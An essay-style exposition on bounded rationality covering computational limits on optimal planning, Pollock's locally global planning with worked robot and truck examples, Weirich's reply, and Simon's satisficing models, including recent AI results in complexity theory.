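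Some prediction errors are unavoidable in chaotic systems, such as the weather, because small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. If the error starts at e and doubles every d days, it reaches e × 2^(t/d) after t days. If the largest acceptable error is E, the forecast is useful for d × log₂(E/e) days. For example, if errors double every two days and the starting error is a hundredth of the largest acceptable error, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Measuring the starting state ten times as accurately would extend this by less than a week.

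But even when chaos prevents exact prediction, an agent can still maximise expected utility, because expected utility theory was designed for choices where the agent knows only the probabilities of the outcomes. A farmer can't know whether it will rain on a particular day three months ahead, but can use the usual rainfall for the season to choose the crop with the highest expected yield.

Surprises, like those at Savage's picnic, are a greater problem. Pollock imagines a planetary rover that discovers that sand of a certain colour is loose and bogs it down, so it must change its routes. A complete plan made before landing would have needed instructions for this discovery and for every other one the rover might make.

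### Which results depend on P versus NP

The table separates the theorems that establish intractability outright from those that depend on a conjecture.

| Problem | Difficulty | What its intractability depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect play in n × n chess, with no limit on the length of games | EXPTIME-hard | Nothing unproved |
| Planning with partial observation and no limit on steps | Undecidable | Nothing unproved |
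| Classical planning | PSPACE-hard | P differing from PSPACE |
| Planning with partial observation and a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-hard | P differing from PSPACE |
| Calculating or estimating probabilities in a Bayesian network | NP-hard | P differing from NP |

The results about planning are more secure than the results about probabilities, because PSPACE problems such as planning could still be intractable even if P equals NP.

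On 3 December 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on his blog, Computational Complexity, that he didn't expect to see P versus NP settled in his lifetime. A proof that P differs from NP must show that every efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks nobody understands computation well enough to do this. Aaronson is more hopeful, and wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

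Aaronson's optimism followed several AI proofs. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, by showing that machines that can only add and multiply can't efficiently calculate a quantity called the permanent. For an ordinary computer, the permanent is as hard to calculate as the number of solutions to an NP problem. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof doesn't settle P versus NP, because machines that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers.

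By contrast, another result gave a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so as to satisfy a list of constraints, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Many theorems assumed it. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation, then raised it to 96 per cent after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

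The new algorithm does not help a real agent. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (constraints), more than any computer could store. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm also does not improve on the best known method for the travelling salesman problem, which still takes about 2ⁿ steps.

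A third result concerns approximation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI had proved the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. For example, a planner might want to divide the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible cross between them. A known polynomial-time method guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard. This limits what an agent can guarantee in every case, but 87.8 per cent may be enough for its purposes.

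A solution to P versus NP might therefore matter less to this argument than it seems. In his December post, Fortnow points out that even if P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use. Existing programs could also solve almost all the problems people care about even if P differs from NP.

### Worst cases and real cases

Real problems are often much easier than the worst cases in these theorems. Modern programs for problems like 3-SAT try settings one at a time, but when they reach a contradiction, they work out which choices caused it and add a constraint that forbids that combination. A single dead end can therefore rule out a vast number of other settings. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat these programs in practice. He also says that, apart from breaking codes, few remaining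 practical problems would need P to equal NP.

Machines have found proven global maxima among enormous numbers of options. In 2006, David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Their program calculated a length that no tour could be shorter than, and kept raising it until it matched the length of the best tour found, without listing all the possible tours. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The same kind of reasoning solves the block problem, where no plan could earn more than $15,900 and the best plan earns that amount.

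The theorems support the view that no finite machine has an efficient method for finding the best course in every rich domain. They don't establish the argument's stronger conclusion, that no finite machine can find the best course in any such domain. To defend that conclusion, a critic has to show that the particular problems an agent faces lack usable shortcuts.

### Exploiting structure

Boutilier and colleagues argue that many planning problems have shortcuts, because most actions depend on only a few features of the world and change only a few. For example, when an office robot tidies the laboratory, it doesn't matter whether anyone has asked for coffee. A program that describes the world by its features, rather than by listing its states, can treat states that differ only in irrelevant features as one.

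They also mention that experts in operations research often simplify a problem by hand, leaving out features that seem irrelevant. That can make the problem easy, but the machine then finds the best course of action in the simplified model, which may not be the best in the real world. Pollock calls such models toy problems, and he warns that the best policy for a larger problem may not contain the best policy for a smaller one inside it. The delivery robot's charging plan, for example, was good until the package had to be considered too.

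Finding such shortcuts also takes time. An agent that has to work out which of 300 features it can safely ignore faces another search, over 2³⁰⁰ possible sets. It can use rules of thumb to choose, but then it has no guarantee that the features it ignores are irrelevant.

### Sampling possible futures

In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published a way to plan without surveying the states. The agent uses a simulator of the world to try each available action several times from its current situation. It does the same from each resulting situation, to a chosen depth, then works backwards through the results to estimate which first action is best.

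If the agent has k actions, tries each one C times and looks ahead to a horizon of H steps, it needs about (kC)^H simulated moves. This number doesn't depend on how many states the world has, so it is the same for 400 states as for 2³⁰⁰, but it grows exponentially with H. With 10 actions and 10 trials of each, looking 5 steps ahead takes about 10¹⁰ moves, and looking 10 steps ahead takes about 10²⁰. Kearns and colleagues also proved that any method with access to the world only through such a simulator must, in the worst case, take time exponential in the horizon.

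This answers the second premise's claim about features but not its claim about steps. An agent that discounts the future heavily can use a short horizon and still choose a nearly best action. A patient agent, which cares almost as much about the distant future as about tomorrow, has to look much further ahead. The method therefore needs the most computation for the kind of agent that Elster admires for investing and waiting. It also requires a reliable simulator, which an agent has for chess but not for a career or an unexplored planet.

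### Game programs and AI systems

Chess programs illustrate the difference between global optimisation and very good approximation. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, programmers have calculated tables that give the result of perfect play. A program using these tables has, in effect, a universal plan for those endgames. Earlier in the game, it searches a limited number of moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. The best programs can beat any human this way, but new versions still beat older ones, so the older ones weren't playing perfectly.

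Recent AI systems have also reached global optima in mathematics. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the usual school method takes about n³ steps, and since the 1960s mathematicians had looked for the smallest possible exponent. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released a method with an exponent as close to 2.25 as one likes. Aaronson reports that in November the company proved that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. A finite machine therefore found the best exponent and proved that it was the best, even though there are infinitely many possible methods.

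Most of the October results were different, because they required only a correct proof, not the best one. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the unique games conjecture for years, found OpenAI's proof bizarre and thought a more natural one might exist. The system also failed on more than 90 per cent of the problems OpenAI gave it. It is very good at searching, but its successes don't show that it can find the best option whenever there is one.

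These mathematical problems also differ from the ones that agents face in life, because the exponent of a multiplication method doesn't depend on the weather, other people's actions or future discoveries. An AI system that plans a company's next ten years may well produce a better plan than any person could. To show that the plan was globally best, it would need an upper limit on what any plan could achieve, like the $15,900 in the block problem, and proof that its own plan reached that limit. Nobody knows how to calculate such a limit for a company. Pollock makes the stronger claim that outside toy problems there is usually no best plan to find.

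## Pollock's view that there is no best plan to find

The argument about finite machines allows that a best plan may exist but be too hard to find. Pollock treats that difficulty as secondary to a logical objection. He argues that, outside toy problems, nobody can define "the best plan" so that an agent should normally expect one to exist. More computing power wouldn't help if there is no best plan to find.

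### Why agents must compare plans and not single actions

Classical decision theory, as Pollock describes it, has an agent choose its actions one at a time. In his counterexample, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver to the same place in a one-ton truck. Both loads fit in the truck together, but the weight might damage the springs. Pollock gives no figures, so suppose each delivery adds 100 units of utility, each trip subtracts 10, and an overloaded trip has a one-in-five chance of damage that subtracts 150. The risk of damage then lowers the expected utility of an overloaded trip by 30.

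| Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take only the gold | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Take only the silver | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Take both on one trip | 200 − 10 − 30 = 160 |
| Take the gold on one trip and the silver on another | 200 − 20 = 180 |

If the agent compares only the three single trips, it overloads the truck. The two lighter trips would be better together, but each is worth less by itself than the overloaded trip. The trip with the gold is a good choice only because it is part of a good plan.

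A defender of the classical theory could reply that the value of taking the gold depends on what the agent does next. If the agent will come back for the silver, the first trip begins a course worth 180. Pollock can accept this reply, because it means an action has no definite expected utility until someone specifies the rest of the course. An agent that specifies the rest is comparing plans. Pollock expected most researchers on machine planning to answer, "Of course. So what?" They already compared plans by expected utility, but he thought they hadn't noticed what goes wrong with that method.

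### How an unrelated errand reverses a comparison

An agent needs to choose between two plans only if they compete. Pollock counts two plans as competing if carrying out both would have lower expected utility than carrying out one alone. In his example, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. It could deliver a copy to both, but the second delivery would take extra work and bring no benefit.

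Competition in this sense doesn't divide plans into separate sets of alternatives. Suppose someone planning a wedding wants one borrowed thing and one blue thing. A borrowed blue scarf competes with both a borrowed necklace and a blue ribbon, but the necklace and the ribbon don't compete with each other. Pollock therefore states the rule for an optimising planner without mentioning a fixed set of alternatives: the planner should adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected utility.

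The office robot example shows what is wrong with this rule. Suppose the delivery is worth 20 units of utility, going to office 1 subtracts 4, and going to office 2 subtracts 7. Recharging the battery is worth a net 10, and tidying the laboratory is worth 8.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 16 |
| Deliver to office 2 | 13 |
| Deliver to office 2 and recharge | 23 |
| Deliver to office 1 and recharge | 26 |
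| Deliver to office 2, recharge and tidy | 31 |
| Deliver to office 1, recharge and tidy | 34 |

Office 1 takes fewer resources to reach, so the robot should presumably go there. But the plan to deliver to office 2 and recharge has a higher expected utility than the plan to deliver to office 1. The two plans compete, because delivering to both offices and recharging would be worth only 19. The rule therefore forbids the plan for office 1. It also forbids the plan to deliver to office 2 and recharge, because delivering to office 1 and recharging has a higher expected utility, and a plan that includes tidying has a higher one still. As long as the robot can think of another useful errand, every plan has a better competitor, so the rule permits none of them.

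Pollock rejects the obvious objection that the robot shouldn't be allowed to combine recharging with the delivery because they are unrelated. He answers that delivering gold and delivering silver are unrelated goals too. A ban on combining unrelated plans would also rule out the two-trip plan, and the agent would go back to overloading the truck.

A better objection is that the robot should compare plans of the same scope. In the table, office 1 is ahead by 3 whenever both plans include the same errands. Pollock's *Locally Global Planning* (2000) itself likens comparing plans with different goals to comparing apples and oranges. But matching the scope gives a consistent ranking only when the errands don't affect each other. Suppose the charger is beside office 2, so a robot delivering there saves 5 on recharging. Delivering to office 2 and recharging is then worth 28, against 26 for office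 1. The robot should choose office 1 if it considers only the delivery and office 2 if it also considers the battery, and a third errand could reverse the order again.

### Whether a best universal plan exists

A universal plan covers the agent's whole future, the only scope that adding another errand can't enlarge, so the extension argument doesn't apply to it. Pollock accepts this but rejects universal plans, mainly because no real agent could construct one.

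That objection is computational, and it leaves open whether a best plan exists. If an agent has a finite number of possible actions and observations at each step, and a finite number of steps to live, then it has a finite number of universal plans. At least one of them must be as good as any other, though it may be hopelessly hard to find.

In the 2000 paper, Pollock replies that there is no principled place to end the plan, because an agent always has some chance of surviving a little longer, and what it gains or loses late in life could decide which plan is best. That can happen only if the late gains are large enough to outweigh the small chance of living to enjoy them. If there is a limit to what the agent can gain in a year, a steady risk of dying has the same effect as discounting, so the distant future adds very little to the total and a best universal plan still exists.

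The extension argument therefore shows that there is usually no best plan of limited scope. Pollock's *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003) argues against universal plans from the principle that "ought" implies "can". He doesn't see what use a theory for agents with infinite memory would be to agents without it. In *Thinking about Acting*, he asks what to do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations". A reader who rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can" can accept the extension argument and still keep the best universal plan as the standard.

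### Improving a master plan

Pollock thinks a real agent has to make local plans, which are small plans for particular goals. New goals keep arising, as when a planetary rover sees a sandstorm coming and needs shelter. Pollock says that an agent who had to reconsider everything each time would have to replan his whole life to make a sandwich for lunch.

His alternative is locally global planning. The agent merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into one master plan. It then judges a new local plan by what it adds to the master plan, which Pollock calls its marginal expected utility. If M is the master plan, P is the new plan and EU stands for expected utility, then

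marginal expected utility of P = EU(M with P added) − EU(M).

A plan to recharge the battery may be valuable by itself but worth almost nothing if the master plan already includes replacing the battery soon. A new plan can also spoil an old one, and this formula includes that loss, which the new plan's own expected utility leaves out.

Sometimes the agent has to remove one plan when it adds another. Pollock's example is a robot truck that plans to buy fuel and then discovers a cheaper station. Adding the second plan would send the truck to both stations, although it can fill its tank only once, so it should swap one plan for the other. The general rule therefore covers any change C, which may delete several local plans and add several others:

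make the change C if and only if EU(M after C) > EU(M).

The agent begins with an empty master plan and considers changes one at a time, making each change that raises the plan's expected utility. This rule gives sensible results for the office robot with the original costs. A robot that has adopted the plan for office 1, worth 16, can add the recharge and reach 26. If it first thinks of going to office 2 and recharging, it may switch to that plan, worth 23, but it can later change the destination and still reach 26.

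A master plan is far smaller than a universal plan because it covers only the circumstances that the local plans mention. Pollock considers an agent with 30 plans of ten steps each, where every step is a prescription of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The master plan contains 30 × 10 = 300 prescriptions. A universal plan has to cover every combination of the 300 conditions, which takes 2³⁰⁰ prescriptions if the conditions are independent. Ten more ten-step plans would add 100 prescriptions to the master plan but multiply the size of the universal plan by 2¹⁰⁰.

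Even a master plan can be too large to make all at once. In 2000, Pollock thought that a sophisticated agent might well have 1,000 plans averaging ten steps, or 10,000 steps in all. One of the best planning programs of the time, BLACKBOX, could find a plan of 105 steps. He therefore wanted agents to build the master plan from small pieces and to assume that the pieces don't interfere unless they find a reason to think they do. If the pieces are independent, the value of the whole is the sum of their values.

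Pollock's argument depends heavily on this assumption. He defends it partly by saying that if values changed too often from one context to another, reasoning about expected utility would be impossible. That shows why an agent needs the assumption, but not that it is true. His stronger defence is that people reasonably expect unrelated events not to affect each other until they find evidence that they do. But the agent still has to look for the exceptions. With 1,000 plans, there are 499,500 pairs that might interfere, and about 166 million groups of three. Pollock thought a program could search for interference selectively, by looking for steps in one plan that change a probability or value that another relies on. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether it could do this efficiently, and he hadn't built a planner of this kind when he published the theory.

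### Whether the master plan can get stuck

Locally global planning looks like hill-climbing on master plans, so whether it can get stuck depends on which changes count as a single step.

Pollock's 2000 version of the truck example, which has lead in place of silver, gives a clear example of a local maximum. Suppose the agent has already adopted the plan to carry both loads on one trip, worth 160 on the figures above. Replacing this plan with one to carry only the gold or only the lead lowers the value to 90. An agent that could add only one new plan at a time would therefore have to stay at 160. The rule about changes lets the agent delete the old plan and add both single-load plans together, which raises the value to 180.

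A single change may delete and add any number of plans, so it can turn any master plan into any other. In principle, then, the agent could be stuck only if no better master plan existed. But it would have to consider every possible change to be sure of finding an improvement, and 300 local plans can be combined in 2³⁰⁰ ways. Pollock himself says that no agent can consider them all.

In practice, the outcome depends on which changes the agent thinks of. Pollock proposes that it start with one new local plan, look for adopted plans that conflict with it, and revise the new and old plans until they are compatible. In the truck example, the agent might think of taking the gold alone. This conflicts with the plan to take both loads, because the gold needs to go only once. If the agent drops the old plan and compares values immediately, it finds that the new plan is worth 90 and the old one 160,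 so it rejects the change. If it first notices that the silver now has no transport and plans a second trip, the value is 180 and it accepts the change. The agent thus gets past the local maximum by working through a worse plan in thought, which takes only some time.

Pollock doesn't guarantee that the agent will take this extra step. He assumes only that small repairs will often work, and in the truck example he writes that the idea of making two trips "occurs to the agent". The agent could go a long time without noticing an improvement that needs several new plans, none of them attractive alone. It might also think of making two trips only after the overloaded truck has left.

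### Weirich's reply

The philosopher Paul Weirich agrees that agents often can't optimise among all their options, and he thinks decision theory should adopt some of Pollock's ideas about settling for improvements. But he doesn't endorse locally global planning. He argues that an agent can optimise among its salient options, the ones that stand out to it, and that this has the virtues of Pollock's method without some of its drawbacks.

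A short list always has a best member, so the extension argument can't leave Weirich's agent with nothing to choose. But the agent can still choose badly. Suppose the office robot thinks of three plans: deliver to office 1 (16), deliver to office 2 (13), and deliver to office 2 and recharge (23). It picks the third, even though delivering to office 1 is worth more than delivering to office 2 and it could have recharged afterwards. Comparing plans of different scope has again led to a poor choice, this time because the list left out the plan to deliver to office 1 and recharge.

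Weirich's agent can avoid much of this trouble by listing whole master plans, consisting of the current one and the version that would result from each change it has in mind. If it has only one change in mind, the list has two plans, and Pollock's rule also requires choosing the better one. If it has two changes in mind, one leading to a plan with a value of 23 and the other to a plan with a value of 26, Weirich's rule selects the second at once. Pollock's rule would permit either, although he says that when an agent is choosing between two additions, the better one adds more value.

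So the two methods are closer than their names suggest, and Weirich's rule is better for an agent already considering several changes. Pollock could fairly reply that the rule selects only the best of the plans considered, and that a longer list might contain a better one. This is consistent with Weirich's proposal. Both methods depend on the agent thinking of good options, which a rule for choosing among them can't ensure.

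### Improvement without a stopping point

Pollock says his agents act on plans that are "good enough", but he distinguishes his method from Simon's satisficing, in which an agent takes the first option it finds that meets a set standard. Suppose the office robot is a satisficer with a standard of 20. It rejects the plan for office 1, worth 16, even if it has found no other plan, but it accepts the plan worth 23 and keeps it. Pollock's robot provisionally accepts the plan worth 16 because it is better than doing nothing, and gives up the plan worth 23 as soon as it discovers the one worth 26.

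Pollock's agent doesn't stop looking for better plans when its plan reaches some level of value. Pollock doesn't ask it to find the best master plan, partly because any master plan that leaves some choices open can probably be improved by settling them. He also argues that reasoning about a complex world never finishes, so the agent might go on finding better plans without limit. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an endless search needn't produce endless improvements. The agent might find the best plan early and never improve on it. But it could never be sure that it had finished, so it has to act on the best plan it has found by the time action is due.

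That answer works when circumstances such as a low battery or an approaching storm set a deadline. It fails in a case from Pollock's 1983 article, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it.

Suppose that the wine gains one point of quality each year and the owner will live for ever. Drinking it after ten years gives 10 points, but waiting another year gives 11. Waiting one more year always adds a point, so no date is best. Unlike the office robot's plans, these options all have the same scope, so the difficulty doesn't come from adding unrelated errands. Elster admired the ability to wait, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

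The case depends on the owner having unlimited time. If the owner has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year, the expected quality of a bottle kept for n years is n × 0.9ⁿ. This reaches its maximum of about 3.5 points at both nine and ten years, so a mortal owner does have a best choice.

Locally global planning does not help the immortal owner. Replacing the date in the master plan with the following year always raises the expected utility, and the owner can think of that change in a moment. Choosing among salient dates fails in the same way if next year is always one of them. A satisficer who decided to open the bottle at 90 points would at least drink it. A standard of 91 would give a better wine, and 92 a better one still, but any of these is better than never opening the bottle.

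## Simon's view that choosers look for what is good enough

A satisficer with a standard of 90 points stops waiting and drinks the EverBetter Wine once it is good enough. Psychologists call such a standard an aspiration level.

Simon found no evidence that people facing complicated choices carry out the calculations of the standard theory, so he looked for ways of choosing that need fewer calculations. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he formally set out the idea that choosers look for what is good enough. He introduced the word "satisfice" a year later. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, trace the phrase "bounded rationality" to 1957.

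### The 1955 model

The standard theory starts from a set of options, the possible outcomes of each option, and a payoff for each outcome. Simon kept this framework and simplified each part.

Simon distinguished all the options open to an agent from the options it considers. The agent chooses only from those it considers, but it can look for more if none of them is satisfactory.

Simon also replaces the full scale of payoffs with two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. His example is a homeowner who will sell for $15,000 or more. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1, although any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answers that offers for a house often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. If several arrive together, the seller can take the highest. He adds that two values may be accurate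 enough when money beyond some point matters little to the agent.

With these payoffs, the agent first works out which outcomes would be satisfactory and then looks for an action that can lead only to those. This rule is so cautious that even an action with a 99 per cent chance of a satisfactory outcome fails. In a draft with the same title, Simon (1953) also listed two looser rules, which the published paper omits. An action is acceptable under the first if its expected value reaches the standard, and under the second if the chance of falling short is small enough. Both require the agent to know probabilities.

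Many choices involve values with no common measure. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. Simon gives each attribute its own standard, and an option is good enough only if it meets every standard. If the agent examines options one at a time, it takes the first that is good enough.

Suppose someone wants a salary of at least $40,000 and a commute of at most 40 minutes, and receives three job offers in this order:

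| Job | Salary | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | $52,000 | 70 minutes |
| B | $41,000 | 25 minutes |
| C | $46,000 | 20 minutes |

The person rejects job A because of the commute. Job B is good enough, so they take it and never hear about job C, which has a higher salary and a shorter commute. If C had come before B, they would have taken C. The order of the offers affects which job they take, just as a hill-climber's starting point affects where it ends up.

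A maximiser who could see all three jobs would reject B at once, but would have to weigh pay against commuting time to choose between A and C. Job A pays $6,000 more and adds 50 minutes to the commute, so it is better only if the person would accept each extra minute for less than $120 a year. Simon's chooser does not have to work out how much money an extra minute is worth.

Nothing so far guarantees that any option will be good enough. Simon therefore suggests that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An agent that fails to find one can also consider more options, and Simon calls an agent more persistent if it tends to widen its search rather than lower its standards.

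He leaves open which standard the chooser should relax. If the person in the example had wanted $50,000 and a 25-minute commute, all three jobs would have failed. Lowering the salary standard to $45,000 would let C pass, and relaxing the commute standard to 75 minutes would let A pass.

### How much work the rule saves

Simon's best evidence that satisficing reduces search came from chess. He took two middle-game positions and estimated that there were about 10²⁴ legal sequences of eight moves by each player. Using a method like the one in his model, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them.

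The method starts from a rough idea of what a clearly won position looks like. The player picks a move that seems to lead to one and checks the opponent's replies. If one of them prevents the win, the player tries another move. This takes far less judgement than giving every position a precise value, because the player only has to notice when a position changes from won to drawn or lost.

Two positions are very little evidence, and they may have been unusually easy, because the 1953 draft calls them "combinations", a chess term for sequences in which one player's threats leave the other few sensible replies. But research on expert players, which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot pioneered in the 1940s, found something similar. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), reports that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move. He attributes this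 only partly to satisficing. Experts also remember many common patterns of pieces, which help them recognise the moves worth examining. A beginner with the same standard for a good move would have to search much longer to find one.

### Why Simon kept search costs separate

An economist might object that a satisficer who stops early is just saving the cost of further search, a possibility Simon considered in 1955. If an agent could measure payoffs and search costs in the same units, it could subtract the costs from the payoffs, and there would be a best amount of searching. In an appendix, he worked out the best acceptance price for a house when the seller knows how likely each offer is.

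Simon did not build the whole theory this way because "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs". It also has no set of weights for comparing its goals. The job seeker may not know how long the next offer will take to arrive, what it will be like, or how many dollars a minute is worth. Simon thought his simpler models were useful because agents lack this knowledge.

Guessing the missing numbers, as an agent can under ambiguity, takes thought, and the agent would need to know how much thought each guess deserves. Elster met the same regress with his third condition, which requires the best amount of evidence. A satisficer avoids this regress by starting with a standard it hasn't justified and adjusting it with experience.

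Simon didn't regard satisficing and maximising as opposites. He allowed that an agent might adjust its aspiration level rationally, and that comparing two procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both. He wanted theorists to state the level at which they were calling something rational.

### An organism that needs only enough food

After simplifying the chooser in his 1955 paper, Simon asked in a 1956 companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, how far the environment could simplify the choice. He imagined an organism whose only need is food, which it finds in small heaps scattered through a maze of branching paths. It can see only a short way ahead and store a limited amount of energy. It explores until it sees food, goes to eat it, and rests when it has had enough.

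Four numbers describe the organism and its world:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that a branching point has food | 1 in 10,000 |
| d | The number of paths leading on from each point | 10 |
| v | How many moves ahead the organism can see | 3 |
| H | How many moves it can make between meals without starving | 100 |

Each move brings dᵛ new points into view, which is 1,000 in this example. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power dᵛ, or about 90 per cent. The organism needs v moves to reach any food it sees, so it has to see some within H − v moves. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

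(1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ) = 0.9999^(97 × 1,000) ≈ 0.00006.

The organism gets its next meal more than 99.99 per cent of the time, even though only one point in 10,000 has food. Most of its success comes from its eyesight. Its chance of starving before the next meal would be about 38 per cent if it could see only two moves ahead, and about 91 per cent if it could see only one.

The formula assumes that each move reveals new ground. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer simulation of the organism, finds that vision and fairly direct movement are both important when food is rare, since an organism that doubles back sees many of the same places again.

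Simon concluded that a theorist need not give this organism a utility function, because the organism never has to decide how much better two heaps of food are than one. One is enough. He extended the argument to organisms with several needs. An organism that needs food and water can look for both on the same walk and go first for the one it will run out of sooner, without working out how much water a given amount of food is worth.

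An observer can still describe the organism with a utility function, the simplest of which gives 1 for being fed and 0 for starving. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* represents satisficing in animals by making extra food worth less when food is plentiful, so that a well-fed animal cares more about avoiding predators than about finding a richer patch. In *Is satisficing an alternative to optimal foraging theory?*, Nonacs and Dill argue that biologists don't need satisficing as a rival theory, because models of optimal foraging already generate many different hypotheses to test. These replies don't refute Simon's point about mechanism, which is that the organism can survive without calculating utility, whether or not a biologist finds utility a convenient way to describe it.

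Simon also saw natural selection as a kind of satisficing. In his autobiography, quoted in *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012), he writes that selection "only predicts that survivors will be fit enough", meaning fitter than the competitors that lose. But competition raises this standard. If the organism needs a meal every day, the 0.00006 risk of starving per meal gives it only an 80 per cent chance of surviving ten years. A rival that could store twice as much energy would have almost no risk of starving, and if food were limited, the rival's descendants could replace the original population.

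The environment can also make a human chooser's task easier. *Sorting and filtering as effective rational choice procedures* (2018) shows formally that a rich enough environment lets a simple procedure satisfy the requirements of rational preference. For example, a traveller on a hotel website can filter out hotels without parking, sort the rest by price and take the first. Taking the first acceptable hotel then gives the cheapest one, because the website has already compared the prices.

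### Rational results and rational procedures

In 1976 Simon described his disagreement with standard economics as one about what "rational" means. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate for reaching the agent's goals under the conditions it faces, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. Given the prices and nutrient contents of the available foods, the substantively rational choice is the cheapest adequate diet, no matter who is choosing or how they reach it. An economist who assumes people choose this diet can predict what they will buy without knowing any psychology. A theory of procedural rationality is about the method of finding the diet and the work it involves.

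The two standards also differ for Savage's bettor, who has to name a remote digit of π. Only the correct digit is substantively rational, even if the bettor names it by luck. A procedurally rational bettor considers whether the digit is worth computing and, if it isn't, guesses.

Simon thought it was pointless to recommend the best solution to a problem if no procedure could find it with an acceptable amount of work. For the travelling salesman problem, he wanted a theory of efficient ways to find good tours. Pollock later took a similar view when he asked what an agent should do given its actual cognitive limitations.

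It is hard to say what makes deliberation appropriate. A careless guess and a week of calculation can both be bad ways to choose a sandwich. If the appropriate procedure is the one that gives the best results after allowing for the time, effort and other resources it uses, then choosing a procedure is itself a form of maximising. Simon's 1976 definition doesn't exclude this, though he doubted that agents usually have the information to choose procedures this way.

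### Whether a lower standard makes a problem easier

Simon's argument depends on good enough options being easier to find than the best one. This is usually true in everyday searches. If one job in ten is good enough and offers arrive in random order, a job seeker needs to see ten offers on average, however many there are. But when good enough options are rare or hidden, a lower standard may not help.

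In the travelling salesman problem, deciding whether any tour meets a given standard can be as hard as finding the shortest tour. Suppose the shortest tour is a whole number of kilometres, at most 16,384. If a machine could quickly decide whether any tour is within a given length, it could first check 8,192 kilometres, then 4,096 or 12,288, depending on the result. Each check would halve the range, so 14 checks would be enough to find the exact length of the shortest tour. Therefore, if finding the optimum is intractable, deciding whether some standards can be met must be too.

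In logical formulas, the difficulty can change abruptly. Suppose a formula has thousands of constraints, each involving three distinct true-or-false variables, and each constraint fails for only one of the eight ways of setting its variables. Random guessing satisfies 7/8 of the constraints on average. A machine can guarantee at least this fraction by setting the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the highest expected number of satisfied constraints if the remaining variables are guessed at random.

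Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas in which some setting satisfies every constraint. A satisficer with a standard of 87.5 per cent therefore has an easy problem, but raising the standard to 88 per cent makes the problem NP-hard, as it is for an agent that insists on 100 per cent.

Håstad also proved a stranger result about equations. Each equation says whether the sum of three variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even. If some setting of the variables satisfies all the equations, a standard method from algebra finds it quickly. But if the best setting satisfies only 99 per cent of them, it is NP-hard to guarantee finding one that satisfies even 51 per cent, although a random setting satisfies half on average. So the highest possible standard, when it is attainable, can be easier to meet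 than a much lower standard in a slightly different problem.

For some problems, even a very poor solution is hard to guarantee. *Hardness of Approximation* (Ngo, 2006) gives the example of the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances, where no efficient method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest unless P equals NP. But if going through a third city is never shorter than going direct, an efficient method that Nicos Christofides found in 1976 guarantees a tour at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest.

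These worst cases don't show that ordinary satisficers face hard problems, but they do mean that Simon can't rely on a lower standard alone to make choice tractable. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Cory Wright and Todd Wareham made a related criticism of psychology in 2012. Psychologists often describe a problem that people supposedly solve and, on learning that it is intractable, add that people use heuristics, or quick rules of thumb. Van Rooij and colleagues object that a fast heuristic can't solve every case of an intractable problem either. If people succeed only in some cases, the psychologist should say which.

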